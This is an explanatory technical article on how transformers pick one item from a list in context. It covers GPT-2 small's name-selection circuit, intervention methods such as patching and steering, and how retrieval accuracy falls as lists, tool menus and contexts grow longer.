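# How well transformers pick one item from a growing list in context, and what limits them

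## What must a transformer do to pick one item from a list?

Language models often have to pick one item from several in their input. A chatbot does this when it answers a question about one of six people in a story, and a software agent does it when it chooses a tool from a menu. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and many of them pick the right item less often as the number of items grows.

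In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) give a model a prompt, or input text, in which someone plans to buy a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook. The prompt ends with "First, I will get the plate, the pen, the pear, and then the", so the next word should be "textbook". The four objects are the candidates, and the list length, n, is four. A person would cross off the repeated objects and name the one left over. A transformer has no built-in procedure for crossing things off, so training has to produce one from the parts the network has.

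### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers like because it is small enough to analyze in detail. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token and its position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting code and the results of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

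The word "textbook" is at one position, and the model makes its prediction at another. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head has to copy information about the word to the position where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

A head works at one position and looks back over the text so far. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the recipe. From the stream at its own position the head computes a query vector q. From the stream at each position i, up to and including its own, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between query and key gives position i a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

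sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = W · Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in a key (64 in GPT-2 small), and the matrix W maps the weighted mix of values back into the residual stream. The dot products are divided by √d because they tend to be large for long vectors, and large scores make softmax hard to train.

Suppose a head at the end of the shopping prompt gives "textbook" a score of 2, "pear" a score of 1 and "pen" a score of 0, ignoring all other tokens. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head therefore copies a blend that is about two thirds "textbook" and one third the two wrong items.

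The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights. The score of "textbook" is 1 higher than that of "pear", so its weight is e¹, or about 2.7, times as large. A model can widen that gap by raising the score of "textbook" or lowering the score of "pear". Lowering the scores of "pear" and "pen" by 2 each raises the weight on "textbook" to 0.94, even though its own score is unchanged. Adding a fourth candidate with a score of 0 to the original three would lower the weight on "textbook" from 0.67 to 0.61. This is a small example of the dispersion that Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues analysed in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2025).

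### Three jobs

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head looks is separable from what it copies from there. Queries and keys determine where it looks, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Picking an item from a list then consists of three jobs, which different heads in different layers may do.

The model has to represent each candidate distinctly. The score gap between two candidates is q · (k₁ − k₂) / √d, so if their keys are almost the same, or differ only in directions that the query ignores, the model cannot choose sharply between them. Very similar items can cause this regardless of the list's length.

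The transformer also has to form a pointer, an internal signal at the final token that identifies which candidate to fetch without containing the candidate. A pointer can encode "the fourth item" or "avoid the first one". The model fails at this step when it overlooks a repetition and points at an object it should have ruled out. It might also fail because the signal can take fewer distinguishable values than there are candidates.

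Finally, a later head has to read the pointer through its query, attend to the right position and copy the word there. Even a correct pointer can be too weak to raise that position's attention score far enough above the others. The head may also copy the right word but be outweighed by other heads, since they all add to the same residual stream. These failures all produce a wrong word at the end of the sentence, so the output alone doesn't show which one occurred.

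### The two-name circuit in GPT-2 small

In the best-studied case, the list has only two names, the fewest that still require a choice. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces this behavior in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In outline, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

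The first step occurs at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Earlier heads copy information about "John" to the word after the first "John", and the induction heads attend to that word by matching the copied information.

At the final token, "to", four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (GPT-2's layers run from 0 to 11) attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy the signal from there into the stream at "to". Mover heads in layers 9 and 10 build their queries from that stream. The signal lowers their scores for "John", which leaves "Mary" ahead by a gap like the one in the softmax example.

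The three main mover heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy the name into the prediction. To check that these heads copy, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the heads' value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads write two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the heads' output with output from prompts altered to invert the position signal, the name signal or both. They then measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The results fit 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and T does the same for the name (with 0 for an unrelated name). Position counts for more than twice as much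 as the name, so the combined signal is mostly a pointer in the strict sense.

Knowing the circuit also suggests how to break it. If the prompt has an extra sentence in which Mary had a good day, both names occur twice, so repetition no longer distinguishes them. GPT-2 small then prefers the wrong name 23% of the time. The error rate is 0.4% when the extra sentence is about John instead, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. The pointer seems to fail here, though Wang and colleagues do not claim to understand the failure fully.

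The 26-head circuit is incomplete in other ways too. The model keeps 87% of its usual logit difference when every head outside the circuit is switched off, but a search for counterexamples found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model by very different amounts.

### How researchers test what a part does

An attention head can attend to "Mary" without affecting the answer, so researchers test for an effect by changing something inside the model and seeing how the output changes.

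Ablation removes a part's contribution. The crudest way is to set the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues preferred to replace a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. Ablation can show that a model uses some piece of information but, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, not how the model uses it.

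Ablation can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three main mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named "backup" heads, made up the loss. They guessed that training had made the model robust to broken parts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation. Of the ten heads in the circuit that its intervention could reach, seven respond in proportion to the upstream signal, and all seven counteract that signal even when the model is intact. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like a repair from the outside. Under either explanation, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

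An interchange intervention, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is more precise. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations (the numbers inside the network), then run it on a second prompt and overwrite a chosen part with the saved values. Suppose the first prompt ends with Mary giving the drink and the second with John giving it. If copying the inhibition heads' output from the first run to the second changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", those heads carry the information about whom to avoid.

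The test can detect only the effects of what differs between the two prompts, which may be the order of the names or the names themselves. Copying activations from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary. Wang and colleagues found the inhibition heads with path patching, which limits the change to a single route, such as the one from a given head to the mover heads' queries.

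Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or replacing them with it, to change what the model does. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows a common recipe: subtract the average activation over one group of examples from the average over another, scale the difference to length one, and add α times that vector at one layer. The number α sets the strength and sign of the change, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control. Results vary, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that they depend on how cleanly the two groups separate inside the model. Steering can push the model into states that no text would produce, especially when α is large, whereas an interchange intervention inserts values that the part takes on some actual prompt.

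### Why a signal may need only a few directions

A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. In GPT-2 small, a single head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and the relevant signal may take up far fewer dimensions.

Merullo and colleagues looked for such signals in the weights. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrix through which a head copies information into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. In every inhibition head, one or two components dominated the connection to the mover head they studied. In one head, the strongest component was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting only the strongest component from an inhibition head generally cut the mover head's preference for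 the right name by 7 to 14%, although in one of the four heads the deletion hardly mattered.

They then steered along these directions by replacing an inhibition head's output with α times the direction of its dominant component on 200 two-name prompts. The sign of α determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so it could not have carried a name. Controls using random heads and other components had no such effect.

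Makelov and colleagues objected that changing a subspace in experiments like this one may work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In response, Merullo and colleagues swapped the contents of the inhibition channel, meaning these few directions together, between closely matched prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and flipped the answer in 35% of cases. A vector optimised for this purpose did only somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel is therefore a main route for the choice, but not necessarily the only one, since erasing a preference is easier than reversing it. Ahmad and colleagues note that the wider objection is itself in dispute.

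A single direction is enough to distinguish two names, because one can be marked by a plus sign and the other by a minus sign. Elhage and colleagues suggest a reason to use few directions, which is that different signals share the residual stream and demand for its dimensions is probably high. With three or more candidates, a sign is no longer enough, and the model needs either finer steps along the line or more directions. Merullo and colleagues built their shopping-list task to test how GPT-2 handles this case.

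### List length, prompt length and distance

Longer lists also make longer texts, which makes experiments on list length harder to interpret. In the shopping prompt, each extra object adds about three tokens to the first sentence (a comma, "a" and the noun) and three to the second. Going from 4 objects to 20 therefore adds about 96 tokens to the prompt and moves the first object that much further from the point of prediction. If accuracy drops, the cause could be the number of candidates, the length of the prompt or the distance to the item.

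Wang and colleagues took the inhibition heads' output from prompts with a longer opening, keeping the distance between the two mentions of "John" the same, and inserted it into the original prompts. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so extra text before the list did not weaken the pointer in this circuit. The test did not vary the distance between the mentions or the number of names.

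Chance accuracy also depends on list length. A model that guesses evenly among n listed items is right 1/n of the time, or 50% for two items, 25% for four and 5% for twenty. An accuracy of 40% is therefore below chance for two items but eight times chance for twenty. A model that always names the last item also scores 1/n if the right answer appears equally often in each position, so a chance-level score does not necessarily mean random guessing. A model that sometimes predicts a word from outside the list can score below 1/n.

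The definition of a correct answer matters just as much. On the two-name task, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an answer as correct only if the right name is the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary, and reports 79.7%. Capacity is the largest list length at which a model meets a stated accuracy criterion. With a 90% criterion, GPT-2 small has a capacity of at least two under the first definition but fails at two names under the stricter one.

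## How quickly does accuracy fall as the list grows?

The two-name results for GPT-2 do not show how accurate a model is with ten candidates or a hundred. To measure that, researchers keep the question the same, lengthen the list and record how often the model is right.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (September 2026), using open models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each prompt lists n pairs, each joining a named entity to a one-token obligation. Some prompts then add a block of unrelated filler. The last line asks for the obligation of one randomly picked entity, in the form "The task for … is:". The model needs a binding, an internal link between that entity and its obligation, because knowing which obligations are on the list is not enough to answer.

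An answer counts as correct if the right obligation gets a higher logit than each of the experiment's 24 other obligations, including those not on the list. Random guessing therefore scores 4%.

To measure capacity, Ravulapalli and Chadha draw a line halfway between a model's accuracy on one pair and chance. Their k* is the first list length on the test grid at which accuracy is below that line. For K50, they first rescale accuracy into retained performance:

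r = (accuracy − chance) / (single-pair accuracy − chance)

The value of r is 1 for a single pair and 0 at chance. K50 is the list length n at which a logistic (S-shaped) curve, fitted to r against the logarithm of n, crosses one half.

Suppose a model is right 96% of the time with one pair, 80% with four and 44% with eight, and the halfway line is at 50%. If the grid has no lengths between four and eight, k* is 8. K50 is about 7, because a curve through these points crosses 50% shortly before eight.

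A k* as low as 3 is hardly evidence that a model links entities to obligations at all. A model that could recall the listed obligations but not match them to entities would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so its k* would be 2 or 3.

### Model size and training recipe

Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K50 grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplies K50 by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 6.6. Size accounts for 73% of the variation in log K50. The models come from only four families, and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so K50 could also grow in direct proportion to size. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the relation after looking at the data, and it has not yet been replicated in a study planned in advance. They left out a twelfth model,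 OLMo-2-1B, because its K50 was above 64 pairs, the longest list they tried.

Their wider sweep, which measures only k*, covers 30 models from ten families. One of them, Pythia-70M, scored 7% with a single pair, too close to chance for k* to be meaningful. For the other 29, k* ranges from 3 to 24. Three models reached 24, the most entities the experiment can list, so their true values may be higher.

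Size explains less in this sweep. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, have k* values of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4. The Qwen2.5 models improve with size, but not steadily. Their k* is 3 at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 at 1.5 billion, 24 at 3 billion and 16 at 7 billion. The median is 3 for the 17 models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for the 12 newer ones. "Recipe" here covers everything from the data to the architecture, so the comparison does not show which part matters. Later fine-tuning does not seem to explain the difference, since OLMo-2-7B has a k* of 16 before and after each stage of instruction tuning.

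The recipe effect disappears in the K50 data once size is taken into account, but this is a weak test because only three of those 11 models are newer ones. A bigger reason for caution is that the two experiments' results conflict, even though k* and K50 are supposed to mark the same halfway point. All three GPT-2 models in the sweep have a k* of 3, but in the K50 experiment the GPT-2 family did too badly on a single pair to have a midpoint. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 and a K50 of 38.1. The broad pattern may well hold, but the capacity of any one model is uncertain by a factor of several.

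These figures are for models that were not trained specifically on the task. When Ravulapalli and Chadha trained transformers with only 5 million parameters directly on it, the models learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. The fitted law, extrapolated far below its range, would give less than one pair for models of that size. Among the runs that succeeded, learning a list twice as long took four to six times as many training steps.

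### What filler does to the measured capacity

Accuracy on a single pair fell by a median of 13.7 percentage points across 12 models when 256 tokens of filler were placed between the list and the question. The drop ranged from 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 53.8 for Pythia-410M. These prompts contain no competing candidate, so list length cannot have caused the drop.

How much the filler reduces capacity depends on the baseline. Suppose it lowers a model's single-pair accuracy from 96% to 70%. The halfway line is 50% with the original baseline of 96%, but 37% with the new baseline of 70%. A list on which the model scores 45% is therefore past the halfway line under the original baseline but not under the new one. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that the median model kept 53.5% of its K50 against the original baseline and 96.3% against the new one. Most of the apparent halving of capacity could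 therefore be a general loss of accuracy that also affects short lists.

Capacity and resistance to filler also seem to be separate abilities. In eight models tested with eight pairs, median accuracy fell from 54% to 20% when the filler was added, and the models with higher capacity were no more resistant to it.

### Why a midpoint is not a working limit

Someone who builds a product on a language model cares about the list length at which it is right 95% of the time, say, and a midpoint does not provide that. On the fitted curve, the length at which a model keeps a fraction q of its single-pair performance is

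n = K50 × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. For q = 0.95, this divides K50 by 19^(1/β). The steepness ranged from 0.50 to 1.80 across the models. With a K50 of 20, the steepest curve gives a usable length of 3.9 pairs. A steepness of 1 gives 1.1 pairs. The flattest curve gives less than one, so the model would not meet the criterion with any list. The fit is only approximate for very short lists, but the usable length is clearly a small fraction of the midpoint.

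Ranking models by midpoint can also put them in the wrong order. A model with a K50 of 20 and a steepness of 1 handles one pair at the 95% criterion, while a model with a K50 of 10 and a steepness of 1.8 handles two. Ravulapalli and Chadha derive this possibility from the formula but do not report an actual case.

These results all use a threshold of 95% of each model's own single-pair accuracy. That accuracy was between 91.8% and 99% in 11 of the 12 models, so the weaker ones fell short of an absolute 95% even with one pair.

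Tasks that need several correct choices are harder still. If each of ten retrievals succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answer options of several questions about long passages into one list. When the number of pooled questions rose from three to six, Qwen3-32B's accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%, but the share of groups with every answer right fell from 35% to 9%. If errors were independent, the shares would be 34% and 7%, so most of this drop comes from needing six correct answers instead of three, and only a little from the longer list of options.

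### Questions with up to 640 options

A formula for how accuracy falls comes from a much smaller system. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya, a transformer that reads a text, a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability in a single pass. They kept each question fixed and only added wrong options. If A is accuracy, the results closely fit

log(A / (1 − A)) = a − c · log(n − 1)

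The left side is the logarithm of the odds of being right, n − 1 is the number of wrong options, and a and c are constants. With c = 1, doubling the number of wrong options would halve the odds. One would expect this if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen and adding one never changed how the model weighed the others. The measured values of c were between 0.68 and 0.88, so accuracy fell somewhat more slowly, because adding options increased the right option's lead over any given wrong option.

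With c = 0.8, a model that is right 95% of the time with two options is right 74% of the time with 12 and 61% with 24. After fitting the formula to lists of up to six options, Khan and colleagues predicted accuracy at 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 percentage points on average. The formula failed on a list of 35 labels drawn from five different kinds of question, where its error was 5 to 11 points when there were more than 12 options.

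Two studies tested general-purpose language models on much longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) had models pick the right diagnosis for a patient or the right passage for a question. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) had models find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced sentence among correct Korean sentences. Any two points on an accuracy curve give a value of c, so the last column of the table uses c to compare the results.

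| Model | Task | Study | Short list | Long list | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnosis | Lin and colleagues | 98.5% (n = 5) | 49.0% (n = 640) | 0.83 |
| Phi-4-mini | Diagnosis | Lin and colleagues | 85.0% (n = 5) | 9.0% (n = 160) | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | Passages | Lin and colleagues | 99.3% (n = 5) | 91.2% (n = 160) | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passages | Lin and colleagues | 95.3% (n = 5) | 62.2% (n = 160) | 0.68 |
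| Phi-4-mini | Passages | Lin and colleagues | 88.0% (n = 5) | 28.7% (n = 160) | 0.79 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | Spelling, hard set | Lee and Son | 98.8% (n = 4) | 85.7% (n = 100) | 0.75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Spelling, hard set | Lee and Son | 97.3% (n = 4) | 71.7% (n = 100) | 0.76 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | Spelling, hard set | Lee and Son | 92.6% (n = 4) | 21.2% (n = 100) | 1.10 |

(Lee and Son also print 82.7% for Gemini-3-Pro-preview at 100 options, which would make c 0.82.)

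In the passage task, c is about the same for all three models, but their accuracy at 160 passages ranges from 29% to 91%. This difference comes mostly from their accuracy with five passages. At that length, Qwen3-30B scores 99%, or about 142 right answers for each error, and Phi-4-mini scores 88%, or about seven. The gap between their percentages is much wider on the long list. These values of c are rough, since each is estimated from two scores and a few extra errors near 99% would shift it noticeably.

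GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is the strongest general-purpose model in the table. Between its shortest and longest lists, it scored 77.5% with 160 diagnoses and 68.0% with 320. Its capacity on this task is therefore between 5 and 160 diagnoses if the criterion is 95% accuracy, and between 320 and 640 if it is 50%. Its score of 49.0% with 640 diagnoses is still more than 300 times the accuracy of random guessing.

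Models that do badly on long lists tend to favor items near the start. With 160 diagnoses, the three open models that Lin and colleagues tested took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. With 100 sentences, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first 20 about 70% of the time. The two Gemini models showed almost no such preference, so their errors seem to come from confusing the sentences with one another.

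Writing out the reasoning before answering raised accuracy in some cases but did not stop the decline. Splitting the list worked better. Lin and colleagues divided the candidates into small groups, had Llama-3.1-8B pick a winner from each, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. At 160 candidates, this improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both tasks. The model could therefore tell apart many candidates that it failed to distinguish in one pass over the whole list.

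### More candidates or more text?

In every curve in the table, the prompt gets longer as the list grows. The diagnosis prompts average about 18,600 tokens at 160 options and would reach roughly 75,000 at 640. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge the same problem in their experiment, where they varied the number of pairs and the amount of filler separately but never replaced one with the other while keeping the total length fixed.

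Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant text without changing the candidates. With up to 7,520 extra tokens, Qwen3-30B lost at most 0.5 points on passages and 4.5 on diagnoses, and Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 8.5 points on diagnoses. Phi-4-mini improved on passages. These effects are small compared with the losses in the table, where Phi-4-mini drops by 59 points on the same task. However, the control is limited because the added text is much shorter than the longest lists and repeats a single 47-token passage that states that it is irrelevant. Ignoring that passage is easier than reading thousands of tokens of plausible diagnoses.

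Lee and Son come closest to testing accuracy at a fixed prompt length. Prompts in their hard set grow from 285 tokens with four sentences to 3,084 with 100. They padded the shorter lists with prose, symbols or meaningless lists, which brought the 20-sentence prompts to between 2,404 and 3,398 tokens. The accuracy curves kept much the same shape for most models. When they padded the 100-sentence prompts too, Gemini-3-Pro-preview's accuracy rose by one to five points. HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception, because padding an easier set of sentences with English prose lowered its accuracy by up to 48 points. Korean prose lowered it far less, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount.

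Khan and colleagues use very short options, which mostly separates the effect of adding options from the effect of lengthening the prompt. A question with 24 options takes up only 185 tokens, and accuracy still falls steadily as options are added. The prompts grow so little that their length is unlikely to explain the drop.

Lee and Son's two sets of sentences also help separate the effect of list length from that of candidate difficulty. Both sets contain the same errors to find, but the correct sentences in the hard set include longer and more complex ones, with more of the constructions that people often misspell. At 100 sentences, Gemini-3-Pro-preview scored 99.0% on the easy set and 85.7% on the hard one. The hard prompts are about 700 tokens longer, but the padding results suggest that this makes little difference to this model. So a list of 100 need not be a problem in itself, and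 accuracy depends a lot on how easily the model can mistake one candidate for another.

MRCR, a popular long-context test, instead varies the amount of text and keeps the number of candidates fixed. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, then has to reproduce the response to a specified one of those requests. The eight-needle version always has eight of them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to one million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

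Progress on this test has been fast. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March blog post, lists scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at one million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 in the longest range. In 2025, Chroma found that all 18 models it tested became less reliable as their input grew. Even then, according to Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Gemini 2.5 Flash could find a single fact almost anywhere in a document near its maximum input size, without the trouble earlier models had with facts in the middle.

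Length alone therefore reduces the best models' accuracy much less than it used to, at least with eight candidates. OpenAI's announcement has no test in which the number of candidates changes, so we don't know whether GPT-6 Astra, despite its near-perfect score, would lose accuracy as GPT-5.4 did when the list grew from 5 to 640 diagnoses.

### Tools, overwritten values and missing items

Long lists matter most in practice for tool menus, but the evidence there is the least clear because larger menus also make prompts longer. *Toollery* (2026) reports that describing 220 tools takes about 35,200 tokens, and describing 443 to 457 tools takes between 57,000 and 84,100. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), accuracy was 10 to 16 percentage points lower when the model saw 100 retrieved items than when it saw 10, and the 100 items used ten times as many tokens. *JTPRO* (2026) compared menus of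 500 and 1,000 tools and traced the loss mainly to choosing the wrong tool. When models chose the right tool, they usually still filled in the details correctly.

Many systems avoid putting a long list in the prompt by searching a tool library and showing the model only a few results. Their accuracy still falls as the library grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the right tools that a system finds with the share of its finds that are right. For Qwen3-4B with an ordinary multi-step search, F1 fell from 0.573 with 4,000 tools to 0.520 with 8,000. That drop reflects the difficulty of the search at least as much as any limit on choosing from a list in the prompt.

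In *@SKILLS*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can reliably pick from fewer than a hundred skills (packages of instructions) on its own initiative. They infer this limit from findings about long prompts, long conversations and competing instructions, and do not measure how accuracy changes with the number of skills.

Candidates can also compete when they are successive values of the same key. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, repeatedly overwrote the values for a set of keys and found that retrieval got worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha contrast this with their own filler, which is unrelated to the question. Old values are harder to rule out than unrelated filler because each was once the right answer for its key. But more updates also make the prompt longer, which may account for some of the decline.

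The task in the previous section's shopping list example is to find the one item that has not come up again. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger version of this task. Models were given a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to identify the missing ones. The best of the 14 models, Gemini-2.5-Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2% in June 2025. These scores predate the current generation of models and are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons within the study are still informative.

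Longer documents made the task harder, most clearly for poems. Here too, the prompt grows with the list. Fu and colleagues also tested poems with foreign lines inserted instead of lines removed, which kept the documents similar and changed only what the model had to find. Three models that struggled with the omissions found the insertions with an F1 of nearly 99.5%. Putting a visible marker in place of each missing line improved scores on the original task by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention has trouble with a gap because a gap has no token, and so no key for a query to match.

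## What limits GPT-2 when it looks for the missing item in a list?

In the two-name circuit, GPT-2 small rules out the name that occurs twice and copies the other one. The same method would find the missing item in a shopping list if the model could rule out every object that comes up again. In a 2024 study, Merullo and colleagues tested the limits of this method in small models that were already old at the time. They analyzed GPT-2 small in detail, and the largest model they ran on the task has 6.9 billion parameters.

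### The Laundry List task

The shopping prompt with the plate, the pear, the pen and the textbook is an example of the Laundry List task. Each prompt lists n objects from a pool of 22, and its second sentence repeats n − 1 of them in shuffled order. There are 250 prompts for each n from 3 to 20.

Shuffling the objects and changing the sentence format keep GPT-2 from finding the missing item by copying the original sequence. If the second sentence repeated the objects in their original order, induction heads could often predict the last one by copying what followed the current word in the first sentence, without comparing the two lists.

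GPT-2 small is right 64% of the time with three objects and about 51% with four, and its accuracy keeps falling as the lists get longer. Guessing among the listed objects would give 33% and 25%. In the odds formula from the previous section, the model's two scores give a c of about 1.3, a steeper decline than any in the table of larger models. But with 250 prompts per length, each score is uncertain by about six percentage points, so the true c could easily be below 1.

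GPT-2 has a strong bias towards naming the last item in the list, whether or not it is the missing one, so its accuracy depends heavily on where the missing object appears. Reordering the same objects can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Because nothing in the transformer's design favors particular positions in a list, Merullo and colleagues looked for the cause in what the model had learned.

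The accuracy curve alone is not enough to identify that cause. As the list grows, the prompt gets longer and the list is more likely to contain similar objects, even though all the lists come from the same pool. For example, if two of the 22 objects are easy to confuse and each list is a random draw, both appear in about 3% of four-object lists but 82% of twenty-object lists.

When the model is about to predict the last object, the inhibition heads attend to the objects that have appeared twice and lower the mover head's attention to them. They behave similarly in ordinary web text, where they are most active in lists and other passages where the model should avoid repetition. In a comma-separated list, for example, they attend from the commas to earlier items.

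A long list makes the task harder for these heads. With two names, avoiding one amounts to choosing the other, but with n objects there are n − 1 to avoid. Each head writes a single blend of what it reads from all the repeated objects, rather than a separate signal for each, and the mover head has to pick out the remaining object from these blends.

### Finding the channel in the weights

To study the signal, Merullo and colleagues needed to know which directions the inhibition heads use to influence the mover head. They started from two matrices for each head: the OV matrix, which is the product of its output and value matrices, and the QK matrix, which is the product of its query and key matrices. If an inhibition head writes along directions that the mover head's QK matrix is sensitive to, the product of the two matrices is large. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced,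 measures this:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the OV matrix of the earlier head and W₂ is the QK matrix of the later one. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

Applied to whole heads, the score was close to useless. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting the OV matrix into its 64 components fixed this:

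W₁ = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Component i reads along the direction uᵢ and writes along the direction vᵢ, and the singular value sᵢ sets its strength. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions. It follows that

CS² = Σᵢ sᵢ²cᵢ² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

where cᵢ is the composition score of component i taken alone. The squared score of the whole head is therefore a weighted average over its components, and an average hides an outlier. Suppose that all 64 components are equally strong, that 63 of them score 0.05 and that one scores 0.15. The whole head then scores 0.053, barely more than the 0.050 it would have without the outlier.

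The weighting in this average makes the problem worse because it favors a head's strongest components, which are not the ones that carry the inhibition signal. A label such as 8.6.2 gives the layer, head and component, with components numbered from zero in order of decreasing strength. Component 8.6.2 is therefore only the third strongest in its head, although its score with mover head 9.9 is the five-standard-deviation outlier mentioned earlier. The main inhibition components in two other heads, 7.9.6 and 8.10.1, are the seventh and second strongest in theirs.

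Some other connections in the circuit are just as narrow. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the inhibition heads mainly through two components. When the researchers gave GPT-2 long sequences of random tokens, the activations along these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. But no component stood out in the connection they examined between an earlier head and an induction head, so not all connections between heads rely on a few directions.

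A high composition score shows only that one head could influence another. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues deleted components and measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name, and ranges from −1 to 1. Deleting the best-connected component of one head lowered this score by the 7 to 14% reported earlier, except for head 7.3.

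They also tried the reverse, keeping only one component in each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the best-connected component, and to 0.04 when they kept the strongest. The method thus finds components that matter far more than their strength suggests. But removing the other components still eliminated more than half of the effect, so the channel as they define it does not contain the whole signal.

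*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) supports the idea of narrow channels with evidence from the heads that receive the signal. It applies the same decomposition to the QK matrices of GPT-2 small and finds that, on the two-name task, a few components account for most of a head's attention score. Those components generally trace back to a small set of earlier heads.

A single component of the decomposition need not correspond to a single function. When two singular values are nearly equal, the decomposition can rotate the two corresponding directions almost freely within the plane they span, so only the plane is well defined.

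The mover head also receives signals that have nothing to do with repetition. The component with the highest score belongs to head 8.3, and deleting it changes the inhibition score by less than 0.01. This head seems to attend to words that would make sense next. After a sentence like "I saw the book", it gives "book" about 35% of its attention when the next verb is "reading" and about 5% when the verb is "eating". Amplifying its signal raised the mover head's attention to the relevant word from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied a lot between examples. Such a signal would help little in a shopping list, where every object is a plausible purchase.

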